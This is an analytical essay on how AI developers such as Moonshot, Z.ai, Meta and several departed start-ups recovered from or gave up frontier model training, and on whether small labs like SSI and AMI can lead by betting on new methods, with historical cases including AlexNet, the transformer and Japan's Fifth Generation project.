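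The same report can also be read as a criticism of other developers. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, summarises the report's introduction as saying that open-weight developers in general had improved post-training quickly while most of their models stayed at around one trillion parameters. If everyone refines similar base models in similar ways, open-weight models become more alike while the best closed models pull ahead. In its announcement, Moonshot AI describes K3 as the latest step in a "sustained push" towards larger models, not as a reversal.

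"Correction" seems a fair description if it means a change in how Moonshot divided its compute. K2 was already unusually large for an open-weight model, so the company hadn't neglected pre-training altogether, and it continued to use post-training and distillation. For K3 it trained nine specialised teacher models, one for each combination of three fields and three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into a single model. In October it released K3.1 Pro, which the Kimi website describes as K3 with much more post-training compute. The extra training raised the score on Moonshot's internal test of long programming tasks from 56% to 61%.

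OpenAI and Moonshot could therefore both be right. Pre-training gives a model knowledge and general ability, and reinforcement learning teaches it to use them. A developer that has put most of its effort into one is likely to gain more from the other.

A rough calculation suggests that Moonshot AI needed a larger model as well as the efficiency gain to keep pace with the leaders, whose effective compute is assumed to grow 15-fold a year. Moonshot hasn't disclosed K3's training tokens, chips or chip-hours. If it used 33 trillion tokens, as V4 Pro did, pre-training took about seven times as much compute as K2's. With the claimed 2.5-fold gain in efficiency, effective compute would have grown about 17-fold in a year.

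K3 brought Moonshot close to the frontier. In July it was three points behind Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. It answered more factual questions correctly than K2.6, but its hallucination rate (how often a model invents an answer when it doesn't know one) rose from 39% to 51%. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) adds that K3 was well behind in mathematics and cybersecurity, and suggests that these uneven results could be a sign of distillation.

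Moonshot also had too few chips to serve everyone who wanted to pay for its model. Outlook Business' *What Is Kimi K3?* reports that demand came close to the limit of Moonshot's capacity within 48 hours of the release, and that the company stopped accepting new subscribers.

### Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral

That summer Z.ai, unlike Moonshot, kept the same base model from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 and spent more on reinforcement learning, with longer and more varied tasks. Tang Jie, its chief scientist, argues that a developer should find the one factor most worth increasing next instead of increasing all of them at once. Huxiu points out that keeping the same base model also suits Z.ai's customers, many of whom run its models on their own machines and would pay more to run larger ones. Z.ai's plan for the much larger GLM-5.5 suggests that it had only postponed larger pre-training.

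Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, within days of K3's release. It must have started training the model long before it could see K3's results, so it wasn't copying them. Alibaba's clearest change of method came a year earlier. In April 2025 it released Qwen3, a family of models that could either answer immediately or reason first. In July it went back to training a separate model for each, saying this would give the best quality. The detour took about three months, and Alibaba could reuse much of the work.

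Mistral has changed its architecture twice without returning to the frontier. It became known for a mixture-of-experts model in December 2023, then built dense flagship models in 2024. In December 2025 it returned to mixture-of-experts with Mistral Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model trained on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. The model was competitive among open-weight models that don't reason, but well behind the best closed models. Choosing a proven architecture didn't make up for having far fewer chips than the leaders or for adopting reasoning later.

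Some changes of direction affect how a company sells its models but have little to do with how it trains them. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese search company Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek-R1 came out, while Meta went from promoting open models to releasing Muse Spark as a closed one. Such decisions affect revenue and who can copy a model, but they don't make the model more capable.

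### Why five start-ups left

Inflection stopped competing at the frontier soon after its best technical result. On 7 March 2024, it announced a model that it said came close to GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. On 19 March, Microsoft announced that it had hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of the staff went with them. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to Inflection's models. Inflection's assistant, Pi, had about a million daily users but was free, so the company lacked revenue, and Microsoft made it a better offer. There is no sign that Inflection's method had failed.

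Adept wanted to build models that operate software on a user's behalf. In June 2024 Amazon hired its chief executive and many of its staff. Adept explained that continuing to build its own general models would have required spending much of its attention on raising money. The main reason it stopped was therefore the cost of compute, and Amazon's offer gave it an alternative to raising that money. Adept's goal has since become one of the industry's main goals, so the company seems to have been right about the direction but too early to make money from it.

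Character.AI had millions of users when Google hired its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, in August 2024. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion, about 14 times what the start-up had raised. Character.AI wrote in its announcement that it had needed to train its own models when it started, but that many good ones had since become available from others. The attempt ended because Google made a better offer, which was easier to accept when other companies' models were available. Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, became a technical leader of Gemini, so the deal directly helped Google recover.

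Aleph Alpha, a German company, changed its business without such an offer. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said in September 2024 that having a European language model was no longer enough of a business and didn't justify the investment. The company turned to software that helps governments and firms use AI models, including other developers' models. Its stated reason was a lack of revenue, but its models had also fallen far behind the best American ones, which may have kept customers away.

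01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, had a model in sixth place on Arena's leaderboard in October 2024. Lee said the model cost about $3 million to pre-train. Three months later he said that only large companies could afford to keep training the largest models, and 01.AI moved much of its training team into a joint laboratory with Alibaba. By March 2025 it was building products on DeepSeek's models. 01.AI is one of the most compute-efficient developers in the regression by Mertens and colleagues. Its efficiency wasn't enough to keep it at the frontier, because a rival released a better model for free and 01.AI had too little revenue to pay for the next attempt.

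None of the five companies blamed its method. Founders have reasons not to, especially while they are selling a licence to the technology. Still, a wrong technical direction probably did not end the attempts of Inflection and 01.AI, since both had come fairly close to the frontier. To stay there, each would have had to pay for a much larger model.

All five failed if their goal was to build the best general models. The financial results were very different. Character.AI's investors, for example, made a large profit. Much of the expertise survived, but mostly inside Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Alibaba, which could buy experienced teams without having paid for those teams' earlier mistakes.

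### Companies missing from the record

These ten cases don't show how often companies recover, because a company's outcome affects whether outsiders hear about it. A company that recovers has a successful model to present and often explains what it changed, while one that runs out of money may stop publishing. Suppose 20 companies take a wrong direction and four recover. If outsiders hear about all four recoveries but only four of the 16 failures, half of the cases they know about are recoveries, even though only a fifth of the companies recovered.

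The six start-ups that Chinese investors and journalists called the country's "AI tigers" in 2024 are a fairer sample, because they were grouped before the outcome was known. They were Z.ai, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI. Two years later, 01.AI had stopped training large models and Baichuan had turned to medicine. The other four were still building general models, and Moonshot and Z.ai had come within about half a year of the frontier.

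Two out of six is probably still too high an estimate for start-ups in general, because the six had already attracted large investments and Chinese organisations had released more than a hundred large language models in 2023 alone. The list also left out DeepSeek, so even informed observers were poor at predicting who would get close.

Average recovery times have a similar bias because they include only companies that have recovered, such as Google and Meta. xAI has not yet recovered, and it could take longer than either or never recover. Leaving out such unfinished cases makes the average too short. Whether a company has recovered also depends on the measure. Meta took ten months to reach fourth place on a broad index, but its model was still clearly behind in office work.

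### Money or knowledge of what rivals had done

Google, Meta, xAI and Moonshot knew that a better result was possible because a rival had already achieved it. This made their task much easier than OpenAI's when it developed reasoning models. But this knowledge doesn't explain which companies recovered and which left, because the five start-ups that left had it too. 01.AI, for example, knew how good DeepSeek's models were and could even download them.

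Money explains more of the difference. In the first half of 2025, Meta and 01.AI both found that DeepSeek had overtaken them. Meta spent $14.3 billion on one deal and started again, while 01.AI built on DeepSeek's models. The two companies differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's view that compute matters most in determining who can compete at the frontier.

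Wealthy companies can also buy some of the missing knowledge. Meta hired researchers who had worked on its rivals' best models, and Google paid to bring Shazeer back. A developer with limited resources can read papers and study open-weight models, but it can rarely hire a whole team that has trained models at full size.

xAI had money and knew what its rivals had achieved, yet four months after Musk's announcement it wasn't back among the leaders. Tworek gives an example of the opposite. He says that Anthropic achieved remarkable results in coding with less compute and a smaller team than its rivals, and credits its focus. Good management can evidently make up for some missing compute. But Anthropic used about 70% as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, so its success says little about a developer with a tenth.

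Moonshot is the best example of a constrained developer that corrected its course, and it too needed a lot of money. Huxiu puts its 2026 funding at about $7.5 billion as of August. Meta plans to invest $130 billion to $145 billion that year, about 18 times as much, though not all of it is for AI models. Investors may have given Moonshot this money partly because its earlier models were good, so it is hard to separate the effect of funding from that of skill.

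Companies like Moonshot also depend on investors for their next attempt. Huxiu estimates that Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek together bring in a little over $2 billion a year, while their combined value is about $188 billion, roughly 90 times their revenue. DeepSeek's founder reportedly hopes to spend the company's first outside funding, about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion), within six months and is raising as much again. Google and Meta could pay for their second attempts from advertising profits, but if one of the Chinese start-ups spends its new funding on a model that disappoints, it will have to ask investors for more money when they have the most reason to refuse.

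## Small developers that bet on a different method

A developer that uses the leaders' methods with a tenth of their compute will normally build a weaker model, and one that waits to copy them stays months behind. A small developer's best chance of leading is therefore a method that the leaders neglect. Supporters of this strategy often point to AlexNet and the transformer, which changed the field and needed very little hardware. But a small developer also has to keep its lead after others learn its method.

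### AlexNet

In 2012 most computer vision researchers relied on programs that looked for visual features people had defined by hand. Few used neural networks, which learn their own features from examples. The yearly ImageNet competition tested programs on photographs from 1,000 categories and allowed five guesses for each photograph. Three researchers at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, entered a neural network with 60 million parameters, later known as AlexNet. Their entry had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

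They trained the network for five to six days on two Nvidia gaming graphics cards. If the cards ran at a third of their top speed, training took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The winning entry averaged the predictions of several such networks, but a single one had an error rate of about 18% and would also have won easily.

AlexNet's basic design was similar to that of the networks Yann LeCun had trained to read handwritten digits in 1989. Its training data, 1.2 million labelled photographs, had been collected by a group led by Fei-Fei Li. Large companies had more hardware. In 2012, the same year as AlexNet, Google researchers trained a neural network on 16,000 processor cores, using unlabelled images from YouTube videos. The Toronto team had found a better combination of network, data and chips.

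The researchers set up a company, and Google bought it within months, reportedly for $44 million. A start-up, Clarifai, won the 2013 competition with an error rate of 11.7%, but Google won in 2014 with 6.7% and Microsoft in 2015 with 3.6%. A small team could therefore still win one year after the discovery, but not two years after it. OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google's DeepMind presented in 2017.

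### The transformer

Eight researchers at Google, a rich company, published the transformer in June 2017. They had trained their larger translation model for three and a half days on one machine with eight chips, using about an eighth of the compute of Google's previous translation system. The model scored 28.4 on a standard test of English-to-German translation, two points above the best earlier result. The computation that Barnett counted for all the paper's experiments would cost less than $100 today at the prices Denain and Wu assumed.

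A small developer could have afforded these experiments. The transformer saves more compute in larger runs, but it was already clearly better in a small one. A method that shows its advantage only in full-size runs would be much harder for a small developer to find.

OpenAI, then far smaller than Google, benefited most from the transformer design in the following years. It released its first GPT model, a transformer, in 2018. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in 2019, and in 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, which took about 14,000 times as much compute to train as Google's larger translation model. OpenAI overtook Google, which had published the method, by spending heavily on training sooner. This is probably the best example of a smaller developer taking the lead, but a developer short of compute can't repeat it, because it depended on training at a scale others had neglected.

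The transformer's inventors did less well as competitors. All eight eventually left Google, and several founded companies. Two of those companies, Adept and Character.AI, gave up building their own frontier models in 2024.

AlexNet and the transformer are also a biased sample. People remember them because they worked, but the field has not returned to most of the methods it set aside.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

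Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project was well funded and chose a different method from most of the computer industry. The Japanese government set up a research institute, ICOT, in 1982, with staff from large Japanese electronics companies. The project spent about 54 billion yen, or more than $400 million, over ten years.

ICOT chose logic programming as the basis for computers that would reason with knowledge. A programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer derives answers from them. For example, it can infer that Anna is Carla's grandparent from the facts that Anna is Ben's parent and Ben is Carla's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. ICOT planned special machines that would perform at least 100 million such inferences a second.

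The project largely achieved this. By 1992 it had parallel machines with up to 512 processors, an operating system for them and a new programming language. It had also produced experimental programs for legal reasoning, chip design and biology, and one of its theorem provers settled open questions in algebra. But hardly anyone outside the project used the machines, even though the government gave the software away.

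One reason was that ordinary processors improved quickly. If their speed doubled every 18 months, they became about 100 times as fast over the ten years, and a special machine that started with a tenfold advantage would have lost it after five. ICOT's machines sold in tiny numbers, so they couldn't attract as much investment as mass-market chips.

The main obstacle was that people had to write the facts and rules by hand, which a faster machine couldn't do for them. Neural networks avoid this work by learning from data, and they later succeeded at recognising speech and images, which had been among the project's original goals.

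The parallel hardware also made programming harder. Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, automatically goes back and tries another rule when one fails. To let many processors work at once, ICOT adopted a language that commits to a choice and doesn't go back, so programmers had to write the search themselves.

ICOT spent its money on variations of a single idea. Five companies each built their own version of the parallel machine, but all five were designed to run logic programs, and projects that share a flaw like this fail together. A smaller budget might have forced ICOT to stop and reconsider sooner, though it could also have ended the project before the machines were finished.

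### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever, LeCun and Li have each founded a company that bets on another change of method. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, a system far more capable than people.

*Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, summarises an interview Sutskever gave in November 2025. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said the field was returning to research because more data, parameters and compute will still improve models but are unlikely to produce another leap like those of the past decade. He considered it a fundamental problem that models generalise much worse than people. He also argued that researchers don't need the most compute to find a new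 method, and gave AlexNet and the transformer as examples.

SSI has raised a lot of money without showing any results. Its first $1 billion came in cash instead of cloud credits, according to Axios' *Ilya Sutskever's AI startup raises more than $1 billion* (2024). It then raised $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product*. In July 2026 Nvidia invested another $5 billion. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* gives a total of $8 billion, citing The Economist.

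The deal with Nvidia gives SSI about ten times its previous compute, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Sutskever said SSI has "research that is worthy of scaling up". His company may have found its method with few chips, but it evidently needs many more to build a competitive model. Anthropic spent more on compute in the third quarter of 2026 than SSI has raised since it started.

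Nvidia examined SSI's secret research before investing and says the company has reached significant milestones. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* infers that the research must be making progress. Nvidia's endorsement is weak evidence, because Nvidia makes the chips SSI will use and benefits from the partnership even if the research disappoints.

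In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said that SSI planned to release its first model that month. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in SSI, said he had access to the year's most important new model but didn't name it. Another rumour was that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while people use it. SSI doesn't appear to have released a model since.

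### LeCun's company and world models

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist and started Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI, in Paris. The company has $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). If AMI spent all of it renting H100s at $2 an hour, it could run about 29,000 of them for two years, which is about a sixtieth of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

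LeCun told students in Paris in September 2026 that large language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, as Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports. He wants to build world models instead. In AP's *All the world’s a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building ‘physical AI’* (2026), he says a world model lets an AI system predict the consequences of its own actions.

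His proposed design is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A program that predicts every pixel of a video has to guess details such as the movement of each leaf. JEPA predicts only a summary of what comes next. In a simple version for a robot, training minimises

‖*p*(*f*(*x*), *a*) − *f*(*y*)‖²

where *x* is the present image, *a* is the robot's action and *y* is the image that follows. The encoder *f* turns an image into a list of numbers, and the predictor *p* estimates the next list. To choose an action, the robot can try out several in the model and pick the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

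The formula gives zero error if *f* produces the same list for every image, but such a model has learned nothing. Developers therefore need extra rules that keep the lists different.

The method works to some extent. In 2025, while LeCun was still at Meta, the company trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. With it, robot arms could pick up and move objects in laboratories that were new to the model. Tech Times reports that studies from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported the theory behind JEPA but found that current models are still brittle. AMI co-founder Michael Rabbat says in Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas* that AMI is still doing research and has no plans to announce products or dates.

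However, large developers are also building world models. Mint's *Bots in the real world* reports that Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent each released one within two weeks in spring 2026, and that Google DeepMind has its own, Genie 3. Meta still has V-JEPA 2. Even if AMI succeeds with robots, it might not become a leader in AI generally, because today's frontier models work mainly with text and software.

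Li's company, World Labs, is further along and has a product, Marble, that generates 3D scenes. In September 2026 the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in shares, according to InfoCity's *AMD приобретает разработчика искусственного интеллекта World Labs за $8,2 млрд* (2026). Li is to become AMD's chief scientist, and her leading researchers will move with her.

These companies belong to a larger group of new research laboratories. The Economist counted 29 founded within two years, which had together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. If each had an independent 5% chance of finding a much better method, there would be a 77% chance that at least one succeeded, though any particular one would still very probably fail.

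### Whether the leaders could simply adopt a new method

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the need for a new method may delay AI progress very little. He is answering people who think human-level AI is far off because it requires something other than language models. He doesn't discuss small developers, but his argument has consequences for them.

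He estimates the wait for a new method with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If the last breakthrough was *a* years ago, one version of the rule puts the chance of waiting more than *t* further years at

*a* / (*a* + *t*)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026. If the median wait for an equally important discovery equals the time since the last one, that wait is nine years, with a 25% chance that it is under three years and a 25% chance that it is over 27. For a change as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five. These figures depend on which discoveries one counts. If reasoning models from 2024 count as the last breakthrough, the median wait is only two years.

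ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and Alexander thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up. He argues that the leaders now have so much compute that any of them could quickly train a very large model with a newly discovered method, but that they have little reason to take the risk while language models keep improving. If progress stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried the proposals they already had, and then a return to scaling.

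Small developers have an opening because the leaders may ignore a promising method for as long as their own keeps working, which could be a long time. In November 2026, Zvi listed new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few weeks in *AI #195* and described capabilities as advancing "scary fast". But a small developer then has to beat a method that is still improving, so a new method that would match the frontier in January may be too weak by December.

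Alexander probably overstates how much the leaders neglect other methods. OpenAI developed reasoning models while it was still working on GPT-4.5, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, expects researchers to find an architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on LSTMs, according to Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. One reader of Astral Codex Ten suspected that cost and practicality hold back continual learning more than technical limits do, and that the leaders would pursue it if scaling slowed. Another replied that the leaders are already working hard on every available approach.

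Adopting a method may also take longer than Alexander assumes. A leader would need new training software, and perhaps different data or chips, as MiniMax and DeepSeek found when they made much smaller changes. A robot's world model, for example, needs recordings of actions and their results, while language models learn from text already on the web. Several months seems plausible for a new architecture that runs on existing chips, and a year or more for a method that needs new kinds of data.

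### Secrecy, speed and methods that need little compute

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would get about five months ahead with a secret method 30 times as efficient as the leader's, or about ten months ahead with one 100 times as efficient. These estimates use the lag formula and assume 15-fold yearly growth. The smaller developer would lose its advantage once the larger one used the same method equally well.

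Secrecy can therefore preserve a lead, but it's hard to maintain while raising money. Nvidia invested in SSI only after seeing its research. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, is also an investor. The two companies may not know enough to copy the method, but each new investor or employee makes a leak more likely. In 2025 SSI's chief executive, Daniel Gross, left for Meta. Rabbat stresses discretion at AMI, and Cadena 3 notes that a visible success would attract competitors. But a developer earns no revenue from a model it lets nobody see, and when it releases one, rivals learn that a better result is possible. That knowledge alone helped DeepSeek with reasoning.

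The leaders' larger budgets would matter less if a small developer had a method that gains little from scale. The discussion of *foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, an essay on whether a small group could build human-level AI, includes an estimate of the compute needed by a method that learns as efficiently as a person. A human lifetime of brain activity may correspond to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. That much compute cost roughly $200,000 at the time and might cost $30,000 five years later. Denain and Wu's assumptions give a figure about three times as high, but AMI or SSI could easily afford either amount. If such a method existed and extra compute added nothing, a constrained developer could build a model as good as anyone's.

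But rivals could soon do the same, and the leaders could run more copies of the model. To stay ahead, the small developer would need another advantage that rivals can't quickly buy, such as private data.

A small developer has the best chance if it moves quickly. It can use a five-month lead to win customers and investors, then buy or rent enough compute to stay near the frontier after rivals adopt its method. OpenAI did something similar with Microsoft's money. The largest data centres take years to build, so the developer would probably need a partner that already has them. That partner may ask for a large share of the company or buy it outright, as Google did with the AlexNet inventors' company and AMD is doing with World Labs.
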